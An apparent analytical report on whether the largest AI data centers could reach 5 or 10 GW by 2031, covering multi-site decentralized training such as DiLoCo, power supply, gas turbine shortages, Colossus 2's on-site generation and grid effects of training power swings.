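Only two of them, Hyperion and Stargate UAE, clearly appear among the sites that Epoch AI follows. Stargate UAE is part of the Abu Dhabi campus, and in June Epoch AI expected it to have about 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, less than half of what Fairwater Wisconsin should have in May 2028. The other four were not among the five largest planned sites in November 2026. Either their owners had not started construction, or Epoch AI doubted that they would finish, or it counted only a small first phase.

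Hyperion is the strongest candidate for a 5 GW site by 2031. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in July 2025 that it would eventually reach that size, TechSpot reported. The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* describes a project with ten gas plants and more than 7 GW of generation. Epoch AI estimates that the nine buildings now under way will cost $78 billion for 2,064 MW. At the same cost per megawatt, the project's $200 billion budget would pay for about 5.3 GW of IT power. To grow from 2,064 MW at the end of 2029 to 5 GW at the end of 2031, the site's capacity would have to double about every 19 months.

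A 10 GW site would need 12 to 14 GW with cooling included, more than the 11 GW announced for Amarillo, the largest project on the list. So even the slower pace implied by construction would, if it lasted until the end of 2031, require a bigger campus than any Uptime Institute had found by January 2026. Developers still have time to announce one. They proposed 181 GW of large data centers in 2025, twice as much as in 2024, and Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that proposals continued at that record level in the first half of 2026.

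Most of this power will probably never be used. Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of the proposed projects of over 100 MW, and half of those to reach their full planned power, so it concludes that data centers will use about 25% of the proposed total. Of the projects announced between 2021 and 2024, 12% had their first phases running, and 51% were canceled, stalled, delayed or uncertain. The 25% may be somewhat low because it leaves out projects that open below their planned power. If those projects averaged half their planned power, the total would be 37.5%.

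A low completion rate for the industry is weaker evidence about its largest site, because only one campus has to succeed to set the record. If each of the six giant campuses had a 25% chance of reaching full size, and the chances were independent, there would be an 82% chance that at least one did. The real chance is lower because the campuses face the same shortages of equipment and money, so they are likely to fail together, and because a 5 GW campus is much harder to finish than the 100 MW projects that the rate also covers. Uptime Institute's rate also has no deadline, so a campus that reaches 5 GW in 2035 would count as a success, four years too late for a 2031 forecast.

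## The view that growth will spread over many linked sites

A company that needs more computing can build one bigger site or several linked ones. If companies link sites, total AI computing could keep growing while the largest single site levels off at a few gigawatts. The 4 to 16 GW training run that EPRI and Epoch AI forecast for 2030 could then happen without any site of that size. Eight linked sites of 2 GW each, about the size of the largest now under construction, could host a run at the top of that range.

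Training one model across distant data centers is called decentralized training, though usage varies. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) applies "decentralised" only to runs with many independent contributors, and "distributed" to runs that one developer spreads over several sites.

### Why training has favored one place

A model learns in steps. In each step, groups of chips split a large batch of data, and each group uses its share to calculate a proposed change to the model's parameters, called the gradient. The groups combine their gradients, update their copies of the model in the same way, and begin the next step. Engineers call this method data parallelism. Microsoft's Mark Russinovich explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that a single slow connection can hold up the whole job, because the other chips sit idle until the combined result arrives.

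Developers also split the model itself, for example by giving different layers to different chips. Those methods exchange data many times within a step, so developers usually keep them inside one site and use data parallelism between sites. The time for each exchange between two sites is roughly:

Exchange time = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bandwidth + distance × 5 microseconds per km

The second term is the time light takes to travel through glass fiber. Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles (1,130 km) apart, according to GeekWire. Suppose two sites at that distance train a model with one trillion parameters, and each step takes five seconds of computing. At 16 bits per parameter, each site has to send the other 16 terabits per step.

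| Bandwidth | Exchange time | Effect on training time if chips wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second (a business internet connection) | 27 minutes | 321 times as long |
| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds | 4.2 times as long |
| 400 terabits per second | 0.046 seconds | 1% longer |

The last row uses the maximum that Microsoft's Scott Guthrie gave in 2025 for the company's long-distance AI network, as reported in *Multicluster training*, a set of technical notes.

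Distance adds only about 6 milliseconds in each case, so bandwidth matters far more. Larger models also take longer to synchronize. A model with ten trillion parameters, like the largest that SpaceXAI was training in April, would need 0.4 seconds per exchange even at 400 terabits per second, which would make training 8% longer. Developers can avoid part of this delay by sending the gradients for some layers while the chips are still computing the rest.

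### Training with fewer exchanges

Sites can also exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", each site trains its own copy of the model for a fixed number of steps, then sends the total change in its parameters. A second calculation averages the changes from all sites, adds momentum from earlier exchanges, and produces a new shared model from which every site continues.

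In the example above, sites that exchange updates every 24 steps have 120 seconds to send 16 terabits. If they send the data in the background while the chips keep working, they need 133 gigabits per second. Exchanging updates at every step while keeping the delay below 5% would take about 65 terabits per second, almost 500 times as much. Sending 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 would reduce the 133 gigabits per second to 33.

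Infrequent exchanges make the update less accurate. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging their separate changes does not give exactly the change that all the chips would have made together. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) concludes that the savings "come at the cost of aggregation quality."

Errors can also build up slowly. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training over long fiber links with a tiny network of 22,000 parameters. Sending updates at 4 bits increased the final loss, a measure of the model's error, by 1.8% after 40 exchanges and by 86% after 640, so a short test would have missed most of the problem. The increase disappeared when the central hub applied the same rounded update that the sites received.

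Google ran the most extensive tests of 2026. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) divided the chips into eight groups that do not wait for one another. They also divided the model into 24 fragments and sent one at each step, so each fragment was updated every 24 steps. The table compares average benchmark scores for this method and ordinary data parallelism.

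| Model | Training data | Text, ordinary | Text, decoupled | Images, ordinary | Images, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 26 billion tokens | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 2 billion parameters | 1.3 trillion tokens | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 5 billion parameters | 1 trillion tokens | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| 2.8 billion active parameters | 170 billion tokens | 68.4 | 67.9 | 54.9 | 55.1 |

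The last model activates only some of its parameters for each token, a word fragment or other piece of data that a model processes. The differences are small, and the 2-billion-parameter model's deficit disappeared with more training data.

The tests also showed limits. With 16 groups instead of eight, the smallest model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 33.6, although its text score barely changed. Compressing updates to 4 bits increased the loss by only 0.09%, but compressing them to 2 bits increased it by 32%, and to 1 bit by 83%.

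Google also tried the method over real distances, training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions with links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's announcement of the work (Douillard, 2026), reports that the training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The technical paper calls the comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning a large conventional run would reserve much more bandwidth.

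These models are far smaller than the leading ones. Training the 5-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10²² operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, and Grok 3 took about 13,000 times as many. The tests are good evidence that the method works, but much weaker evidence that it would work at the scale where companies might outgrow a single site.

Decoupled training could also be useful within a single campus. Douillard and colleagues simulated failures among 1.2 million chips that each broke down about once a year. With the chips split into eight independent groups, useful work took up 88% of the available time, compared with 58% for an ordinary run that could continue on fewer chips. A company might therefore adopt it and still build ever larger sites.

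Training over the public internet is a more distant prospect. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, sending 16 terabits would take about three days. Epoch AI found that internet-based training was growing about 20-fold a year and was technically feasible at the scale of the largest training runs, but thought such projects were unlikely to gather that much computing power this decade.

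### Epoch AI's plan for a 10 GW run

The most detailed argument for linking sites is Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, published in October 2025. It describes a hypothetical training run that uses 10 GW of facility power and exchanges full gradients at every step, so the plan does not depend on the approximations in DiLoCo.

The analysts chose 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with about 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. (The study's subtitle mentions a dozen sites, but the calculation uses 23.) A 4,800 km ring of fiber would link the data centers, one near each plant. Together the sites would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia GPUs.

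The analysts imagined a model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token. They assumed 2,000 trillion tokens of training data and a run of about 100 days, for a total of 5 × 10²⁸ operations. The time available for each exchange follows from the batch size:

2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion tokens per batch ≈ 1.8 million steps

100 days ÷ 1.8 million steps ≈ 4.8 seconds per step

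They set a limit of 0.25 seconds for each exchange, or 5% of a step. The gradients would travel around the ring in both directions, and each link would carry about 1.15 petabits (1,150 terabits), the size of one full copy of the model's gradient. Links of 6 petabits per second would carry that in 0.19 seconds, and the distance would add 0.024 seconds. Even if computing stopped during every exchange, the run would take at most five days longer.

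Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, and 15 times the maximum that Guthrie gave for Microsoft's network. It would still be cheap compared with the data centers:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Laying 4,800 km of fiber | $290 million |
| Network switches | $120 million |
| Building the data centers | $90 billion |
| Server racks | $150 billion |

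The network would add less than 1% to construction costs. Even if it cost ten times as much as Epoch AI estimated, it would add less than 2% to the combined cost of buildings and servers. For a company building new sites, saving bandwidth is therefore a minor benefit of DiLoCo. Its larger benefits are that it can use existing links and tolerate failures.

The weakest technical assumption is the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller training runs. Beyond some size, enlarging the batch adds little to what the model learns. If the largest useful batch were only 63 million tokens, the maximum that DeepSeek used for its V3 model, each step would have to take about 0.27 seconds for training to finish in 100 days. Adding a 0.22-second exchange to each step would lengthen training by about 80% unless much of the exchange overlapped with computing. This case is pessimistic because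 the useful batch size appears to grow with the amount of training data.

The power assumption is also optimistic. The 23 plants have 10.03 GW of spare capacity in total, and the run would need almost all of it. Epoch AI acknowledged that these particular plants were unlikely to be available and used them only to show that enough power exists within a region.

Epoch AI expected companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first, despite the low cost of linking sites, and to turn to decentralized training only when they could not get enough power in one place. Above 10 GW, it expected them to link sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. If that is right, the largest training run could pass 10 GW by 2031 while the largest site stayed well below that.

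### What Google and Microsoft have linked

Google has spread training over several data centers since its first Gemini models. According to *Multicluster training*, Google grouped chips into units of 4,096, gave each unit a full copy of the model, and used data parallelism between units, both within and across sites. SemiAnalysis reported that Google trained Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, this way.

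Epoch AI suspects that Google trained the later Gemini 2.5 in two to four nearby buildings, perhaps all on its campus in New Albany, Ohio, in which case they would count as one site. Google has shown that training across buildings works, but a single large campus could easily have powered this run, which Epoch AI estimates needed 20 to 200 MW, and most likely about 40 MW.

OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters to train GPT-4.5. In May 2025, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. That model was 28 times the size of the one in Google's long-distance test, but far smaller than the largest current models.

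Microsoft has made the strongest public commitment to linking distant sites. In November 2025 it announced a dedicated network between its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, and it plans to extend the network to other sites. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. One Microsoft manager described the result as "a network of sites supporting that one job." The company deployed 120,000 miles of new and repurposed fiber for the network.

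At the time, this described a goal more than a working system. Epoch AI estimates that the first Wisconsin building began operating only in April 2026, and Microsoft announced its completion that June, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). The two sites now have about 1,005 MW of IT power between them, less than Colossus 2 has alone. OpenAI trains leading models at Abilene and on Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers with the same network protocol, but that does not mean that one training run spans the sites. No developer has publicly described training a leading model across Wisconsin and Atlanta.

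Distance still limits bandwidth. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Satya Nadella*, Guthrie described a network of one petabit per second between neighboring Fairwater buildings in Atlanta, 2.5 times the maximum he had given for the whole long-distance network. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed that the company aimed to combine the sites for large training jobs, but said it would also use them to generate data and serve customers.

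So far, companies have been adding sites and making them larger at the same time. Microsoft is linking its sites, but Fairwater Wisconsin is also the largest planned site that Epoch AI follows, and Microsoft advertises "multi-gigawatt campuses" as part of the same design. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's Stargate project to exceed 9 GW by 2029 across seven US sites, an average of about 1.3 GW each, with some sites due to pass 2 GW.

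### How inference and reinforcement learning reduce the need for one site

Only part of a company's computing has to work closely together. Inference can be divided among distant sites. Those sites do not have to be close to users, because models often take seconds to begin an answer, and spreading the sites over a region the size of Epoch AI's network would save about 25 milliseconds at best.

Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread across distant sites than ordinary training. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. Chips at distant sites can generate the attempts from a recent copy of the model and send back only the results. A million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, at about 20 bits per token, come to 0.2 terabits, compared with 16 terabits in each direction for a single exchange of gradients for the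 trillion-parameter model.

The distant sites also need new copies of the model from time to time. At 8 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes 80 seconds to send at 100 gigabits per second. If updates are too rare, the attempts come from an outdated model and are less useful for training.

These uses could greatly reduce the size of site a company needs. At the one-third share that Epoch AI estimated for training in 2025, a company with 12 GW would use 4 GW for training. If half of that went to generating attempts and synthetic data, only 2 GW would have to be tightly linked. The one-half figure is an illustration, since developers rarely publish how they divide their training compute, but Epoch AI expected much of the computing in a real 10 GW cluster to go to these more flexible tasks.

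However, work that can be split across sites runs just as well on a large campus as on a small one. The growth of inference and reinforcement learning removes a technical reason to build one enormous site without giving companies a reason to avoid it.

### Why companies may still prefer one campus

Buildings on one campus can share a substation, water supply, spare parts and maintenance staff. A company with ten separate sites has to duplicate much of this, find skilled workers for each site, and deal with each site's local rules. It also needs permits for fiber that may cross several states.

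Long-distance links make training harder because they add points of failure and engineers have to coordinate how distant sites schedule work and save progress. A single campus is also safer if training methods change. Any method that works across distant sites will also work on one campus, but a future method that needs constant communication might work only on a campus. Epoch AI considered current trends favorable to decentralized training but warned that a new advance could reverse them.

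Another advantage of existing campuses is that their owners already have land, contractors and a relationship with the local utility. Three of the five largest planned sites (Fairwater Wisconsin, New Carlisle and Colossus 2) are extensions of operating sites. But companies sometimes drop plans to extend a site, as OpenAI did at Abilene.

A company can keep adding separate sites after its original campus is full. Nadella also told Patel that he did not want to build everything to one specification, because new chips will need different power and cooling. Building in stages solves that problem, but the stages can all be on one campus, so his reason is only a weak argument for spreading out.

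The strongest reason to build in several places is that any one place may not have enough power. Microsoft said it put the second Fairwater site so far from the first because of land and power. How far companies spread their growth will therefore depend more on how much electricity they can get at their best sites than on the cost of fiber.

### What would show that the shift has happened

The clearest sign of a shift to linked sites would be a leading model trained across sites hundreds of kilometers apart, with no single site supplying most of the computing. The size of the largest site would also have to stop rising while total AI capacity kept growing. Both signs are needed because that size could level off for lack of money, and a developer could train a model across distant sites while individual sites were still getting larger.

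If the largest data center stopped growing for about a year, that would be weak evidence that growth is spreading over many linked sites, because known construction already implies such a pause between early 2027 and May 2028, when Fairwater Wisconsin should overtake Colossus 2. It would be much stronger evidence if the largest site stayed near 2 to 3 GW into 2030 while total capacity continued to double.

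A fall in the largest site's share of all AI capacity would also suggest that growth was spreading. New Carlisle had about 2.5% of the world's AI data center power in late 2025, and Colossus 2 now has about 8% of the IT power in Epoch AI's database. However, the second share could fall simply because researchers had found more sites. The database held 86 sites in September 2026, according to Epoch AI, and 99 by early December.

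Companies' choices at sites with room to grow would be more revealing. If Meta could get power for a 5 GW campus at Hyperion but stopped at 2 GW and linked it to new sites elsewhere, that would show that Meta preferred to spread out. If Meta built elsewhere because it couldn't get more power in Louisiana, Hyperion would still have stopped growing, but a new power plant could allow it to grow again.

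## Whether enough electricity can reach one place

A site with 5 GW of IT power needs 6 to 7 GW of electricity at full load, and a 10 GW site needs 12 to 14 GW. Both amounts are small next to the 485 GW that US power plants produce on average, but it is difficult to bring that much power to one site within a few years. A gas turbine ordered now takes about five years to arrive, and a grid connection often takes longer. Power for the largest sites in 2031 therefore depends mostly on orders that companies have already placed or will place very soon.

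### Why one point is harder to supply than many

Power reaches a large site over high-voltage transmission lines that end at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Grid operators plan these connections so that the system keeps working when any one line, transformer or power plant fails. If each line near a site can carry 500 MW, a 1 GW site needs three lines, so that two remain if one fails. Ten 100 MW sites in different places may need no new lines, because each can use spare capacity on existing ones. The hypothetical 10 GW training run in the previous section likewise used spare capacity from 23 power plants.

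A very large site also changes how much reserve the grid needs. Operators keep some plants ready to replace the largest generator that could suddenly fail, often a nuclear reactor of about a gigawatt. A data center poses the opposite risk, because if a fault disconnects a 5 GW site, the grid suddenly has several reactors' worth of excess power. Nvidia points out that this energy has no outlet. Demand on a grid is normally smooth because millions of customers switch things on and off at different times. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on designing data centers and grids together, argues that demand from a campus full of synchronized chips isn't averaged out in this way.

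Before a grid operator connects a large customer, it studies whether the system can serve that customer safely and which upgrades this would require. The number of requests has overwhelmed this process in some places. In Texas, requests to connect large loads, mainly data centers, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, according to *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a report for the International Energy Agency (IEA) by Spencer and Singh (2026). The highest demand recorded in Texas is 85 GW. Developers will probably complete only a fraction of these projects, but the operator still has to study them, and serious projects wait alongside speculative ones.

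Utilities and their suppliers also had little recent experience with rapid growth. Anthropic noted in 2025 that US electricity demand had grown by less than 1% a year for two decades, and estimated that the country's AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028.

### How long the equipment takes

The waiting times in the table come from Spencer and Singh. The last column adds them to December 2026.

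| Item | Wait | Arrival if a company applies or orders now |
|---|---|---|
| Large transformer | 2 to 3 years on average | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years | Late 2031 |
| Grid connection | As long as 5 to 10 years in many places | Late 2031 to late 2036 |

Transformers are therefore a minor problem for a site due to open in 2031, but waits for turbines and grid connections can make it open late. A company starting from nothing today could easily have neither by the end of 2031.

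Most of the demand behind the gas turbine shortage comes from buyers other than data centers, so AI companies have to compete for turbines with utilities on several continents. Buyers in the United States ordered about 54 GW of gas turbines in 2025, and only about 10% of that was clearly for data centers directly. Buyers elsewhere placed nearly 60% of the world's orders. These figures imply worldwide orders of roughly 130 GW in one year, more than twice the 50 to 60 GW that the leading manufacturers can produce.

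Turbine manufacturers are expanding cautiously because they went through a long period of weak orders. GE Vernova planned to reach 20 GW a year by mid-2026 and 24 GW by 2028. Siemens Energy plans to grow from 17 GW in 2024 to 30 GW between 2028 and 2030. Makers of small turbines are more ambitious, and Caterpillar plans to increase its turbine production by 250% by 2030. The extra output could shorten the wait for turbines before 2031, though manufacturers first have to work through their backlog.

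### Ways around the queue

The most popular way to avoid waiting for the grid is to build a gas power plant next to the data center. The main drawback is reliability. Data centers typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year, but a gas turbine is available only 85 to 95% of the time. Suppose a 1 GW site has exactly twenty 50 MW turbines, each available 95% of the time, and they fail independently. All twenty would be available at once only about 36% of the time:

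0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

An owner who generates electricity on site needs spare turbines to cover failures. Spencer and Singh estimate that 1 GW of demand requires 1.3 to 1.7 GW of on-site generation, or more. Smaller turbines require less spare capacity, because each failure removes less power, but they cost more per kilowatt. Spare turbines don't help if all the turbines depend on a single pipeline and it fails, so some owners also need stored liquid fuel or diesel generators. With less reliable turbines, on-site electricity costs at least three times as much as the cheapest industrial grid power in Texas and Louisiana.

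The largest estimate of how much of this generation companies want comes from the Better Data Center Project, which studies pollution from data centers' power supplies. Its *How AI is powered* (2026) cites 177 GW of planned gas capacity, a figure from the group's October 2026 report *The AI Gas Rush*. This covers projects in which data centers secure their own dedicated generation as a main source of power instead of relying only on a utility. The total is not reduced for projects that may fail. With the usual reserve capacity, 177 GW of generation could serve about 104 to 136 GW of demand.

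Most of the 177 GW of planned on-site gas capacity will not exist by 2030. The leading turbine makers would need about three years of their entire output to supply it, although some projects will use engines or other equipment. The IEA also tracked 50 GW of planned on-site plants by satellite and found that, in February 2026, construction had not begun on 75% of that capacity, 11% had visible structures, and about 5% was complete. Spencer and Singh expect 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas worldwide by 2030, or 8 to 15% of the 177 GW. After allowing for reserve capacity, they estimate it could serve 9 to 20 GW of demand.

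A developer can also build beside an existing power plant, where generators and strong transmission lines are already in place, but the plant's output then limits the size of the site. In 2025 Amazon agreed to buy up to 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, one of the largest deals of its kind. That would cover about 30% of what a site with 5 GW of IT power needs. Technology companies have also announced plans for about 45 GW of small modular reactors, a new type of nuclear plant, but the first ones are not expected to start up until around 2030.

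Some customers get a faster connection by agreeing to use less power at certain hours. A grid has to be large enough for its few busiest hours, so it has spare capacity for most of the year. A site that switched off completely for 100 of the busiest hours would lose only about 1% of its annual computing time. SpaceXAI accepted such terms at Colossus 1. According to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*, the local utility can reduce the site's supply when the grid is under stress, and it approved 150 MW first, with another 150 MW planned after further upgrades.

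Software can make these cuts less disruptive. Nvidia's *Blowing Off Steam* describes a system that Emerald AI worked on with Nvidia, EPRI, the British grid company National Grid and the data center operator Nebius. It lowered an AI site's power use during peak demand while the most important jobs kept running. A site can also draw on batteries instead of the grid for a few hours. Spencer and Singh expect battery capacity at data centers, excluding short-term backup units, to grow from about 5 GW to between 20 and 25 GW by 2030. But neither batteries nor flexible software can replace a transmission line, because the site still needs a connection large enough to supply it the rest of the time.

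### How Colossus 2 gets its power

Colossus 2 is the best test of how much power a company can supply to a data center without the grid. Only a small gas line serves the data center in Memphis, so SpaceXAI put its turbines on a former power plant site across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and sends the electricity to the buildings over its own power lines. In mid-May 2026 the data center had no grid power, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*.

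SpaceXAI had 18 turbines in Southaven in the summer of 2025, 27 with a combined 495 MW by late that year, and about 59 with roughly 1.3 GW by mid-May 2026. It could add 800 MW in about half a year because it did not wait for large new machines. The turbines averaged only 22 MW, many were on trailers, and the company rented much of the fleet. One rental firm, Solaris Energy Infrastructure, had committed about 1,140 MW to SpaceXAI, two thirds of its order book, so few rivals could have done the same at that time.

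| Source | Capacity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary turbines in Southaven | About 1,300 MW | In place in mid-May 2026 |
| Permanent turbines in Southaven | About 1,240 MW | Air permit in March 2026, none in place in mid-May |
| Five large turbines from Doosan Enerbility | 1,900 MW | On order |
| Public grid | More than 100 MW | Approved, though Musk has spoken of almost a gigawatt |

The site seems to run with very little reserve. Its facility power in mid-June was about 1,324 MW, almost the same as the turbines' combined capacity a month earlier. By the IEA's ratios, a site that size should have 1.7 to 2.3 GW of generation. At the usual 60 to 80% of facility power, its average draw would have been only about 790 to 1,060 MW, which left some room for breakdowns. SpaceXAI could presumably also slow some of its training when a turbine failed.

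By late October facility power had grown to about 1,680 MW, so the 59 turbines alone could no longer run every chip at full speed. In September, Morales (2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*) reported that the company was building a 1.2 GW power plant to bring its systems fully online. The plant is probably the 41 permanent turbines that Mississippi approved in March.

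How much power the new plant would add depends on whether its permanent turbines replace the temporary, trailer-mounted ones or run alongside them. Mississippi lets the temporary turbines run without a permit for up to a year, though opponents are disputing that exemption in court. If the permanent turbines replace them, total generation will hardly change. If both sets run together, the site will have about 2.5 GW, enough for the 2.4 to 2.5 GW of facility power projected for early 2027 but with no reserve. The Doosan turbines would provide a reserve, but the failure of just one would remove 380 MW.

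Batteries play a smaller part in the supply. Cleanview counted 119 Tesla Megapacks, with about 120 MW of capacity, at the older Colossus 1 but listed none at Colossus 2. SpaceXAI bought $430 million worth of Megapacks in 2025, so it may have more than satellite images have shown.

Colossus 2 shows that a company can set up more than a gigawatt of power in about a year without a grid connection. Larger sites are more awkward to power this way because they need so many turbines. With turbines of the same average size as those at Colossus 2, a site with 5 GW of IT power would need around 300, and a 10 GW site around 600, not counting any reserve.

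### Why training makes demand swing

All the chips in a large training run calculate at the same time, then wait while they exchange results. Researchers from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia recorded the power use of a large training job on servers with H100 chips (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, 2025). A chip draws close to its maximum power while it calculates and can fall close to its idle level while it waits. Depending on the job, each cycle takes anywhere from a second or less to tens of seconds. Most of the variation the researchers recorded was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. Power also drops when the system saves a copy of the model.

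*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a simple estimate of the size of these swings. An H100 draws 700 watts at most and about 100 when idle, and its power supply is 90% efficient:

Swing per chip = (700 − 100) ÷ 0.90 ≈ 667 watts

For 100,000 chips, as in the first phase of Colossus 1, that comes to 67 MW. The swing is bigger with newer chips and larger sites. Chips use about 57% of a site's IT power, so if one job filled a site and the chips' power dropped to the same share of its maximum, demand would swing by roughly half of IT power. That would be more than 600 MW at Colossus 2 and about 2.5 GW at a 5 GW site. These are worst cases that assume no remedy, and real sites usually run several jobs.

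Generators cannot follow such rapid changes in demand. In one case Spencer and Singh describe, demand from part of a training site rose from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A fast gas turbine can raise its output by about half its capacity per minute, so a 50 MW turbine would need almost a minute to make the same change. A large grid can absorb the difference more easily than a small private power plant, so batteries or other storage are especially important at sites such as Colossus 2.

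The frequency of the swings matters as well as their size. Power systems have natural frequencies, and repeated small swings at one of them can build up into a large oscillation. Long transmission lines between regions respond to frequencies below about 1 cycle per second, generators close to one another to about 1 to 2.5, and the shafts of large turbines to 7 to more than 100. The frequencies of the swings that Choukse and colleagues measured overlap with the two lower ranges.

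In January 2019, swings of about 200 MW at a faulty power plant in Florida set off oscillations that ended only when the plant went out of service. They caused no serious disruption, but a gigawatt training site could produce larger swings. Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025), in *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale*, describe a blackout for millions of Americans as the worst case. Siemens Energy's *Impact of the AI datacenter on the nearby generation plant* (2025) warns of early damage to generators near a site, though the company sells equipment to prevent it.

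Choukse and colleagues tested three remedies, using a mixture of real hardware and simulation.

| Remedy | How it works | Result or cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Chips do extra calculations while they wait | Slows training by less than 5% | Wastes energy, and a fault in the extra work can crash the training job |
| Chip controls | The chip keeps its power above a set floor and changes it gradually | 10.5% more energy with the floor at 90% of maximum | Cannot meet the strictest limits, and causes some wear |
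| Storage in the racks | Batteries or capacitors charge during pauses and discharge during calculations | Wastes little energy and can lower peak demand | Expensive, and long changes in demand need a lot of storage |

The limits vary by utility. A utility may restrict how fast a site's demand can rise or fall, how far it can vary over short periods, and how much of the variation can be at dangerous frequencies. In one of the paper's examples, a utility allows a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW. Nvidia's chip controls could not meet that limit, because they still let a chip's power vary by at least 20% of its maximum.

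The researchers recommend using storage in the racks for the regular swings in demand and chip controls for the changes when a job starts or stops. They also recommend that very large sites add bigger batteries and a monitoring system that can slow or disconnect equipment if an oscillation begins. The choice of method matters more where electricity is scarce. If smoothing demand takes 10.5% more power, a job that would otherwise average 1 GW would use another 105 MW.

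Running many separate jobs reduces the problem only if their power use doesn't rise and fall together. With random timing, the combined swing of seven equal jobs would be about 2.6 (the square root of seven) times that of one job. If the jobs synchronized, it would be seven times as large. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which jobs that share one power limit can synchronize because they slow each other down at particular moments.

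Spreading one training job over several sites does not necessarily smooth out its swings in power demand. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes how demand would rise and fall together at sites that exchange results at every step, even if they connect to different substations. Training methods with fewer exchanges, such as DiLoCo, should make these swings less synchronized.

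Power swings probably won't limit the size of data centers, because the remedies already exist and cost little compared with the chips. But the swings do give utilities another reason to study a large site carefully and attach conditions to its connection.

### Where Epoch AI and the IEA disagree

*Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (Ho, Edelman, You and colleagues at Epoch AI, December 2025) argues that power is less of a bottleneck than most people believe, because AI developers can pay more for it than other customers. Epoch AI had earlier thought that companies would probably get enough chips and capital but might run short of power by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

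According to the IEA, an advanced AI data center costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including its computers, while gas turbines cost $1,450 to $2,500 per kilowatt. Even with 70% more turbines than the site needs at full load, they would add at most about 11% to the cost. Companies seem willing to pay this. Anthropic recently bought commitments for 1.7 GW of large gas generators for $3.4 billion, according to Better Data Center Project.

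The IEA is more cautious about how much spending can achieve. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, according to *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026). The outlook projects that data centers will double their electricity use by 2030, but expects slow grid connections and equipment shortages to hold back some projects. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) lists Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland among the places where planned projects far exceed what the grid can now support.

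Both sides expect AI's power use to grow quickly, but they disagree about whether a company can shorten the wait for power by paying more. Spencer and Singh doubt that on-site gas is reliably faster than the grid for large projects, because it depends on the same scarce turbines. A high bid can move one buyer up the queue, but the buyer it displaces waits longer, and the total supply of turbines grows only when manufacturers expand.

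This somewhat favors Epoch AI's side on the size of the largest site, because one determined company is enough to set the record. SpaceXAI did so with rented turbines despite the shortage. But Meta, though wealthy, has had to wait for gas plants at both Prometheus and Hyperion.

Epoch AI's essay is also about the United States as a whole, and a country can have plenty of power without having 10 GW available in any one place. The IEA's outlook doesn't depend on giant campuses either, since its 93 sites average about 540 MW each. Epoch AI came closest to addressing a single site in its study of a hypothetical national AI project. It concluded that a government-led effort could power a very large training run at one site without electricity becoming a tighter limit than chips for some time. A private company would be less able to reserve turbines or speed up permits.

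### What this means for 5 GW and 10 GW sites

The table shows what each size would require, measured by IT power. On-site generation includes the IEA's reserve of 30 to 70%.

| | 5 GW site | 10 GW site |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 6 to 7 GW | 12 to 14 GW |
| Share of Texas's record demand | 7 to 8% | 14 to 16% |
| Generation if the site has no grid connection | 8 to 12 GW | 16 to 24 GW |
| Share of the leading turbine makers' current annual output | 13 to 24% | 26 to 48% |

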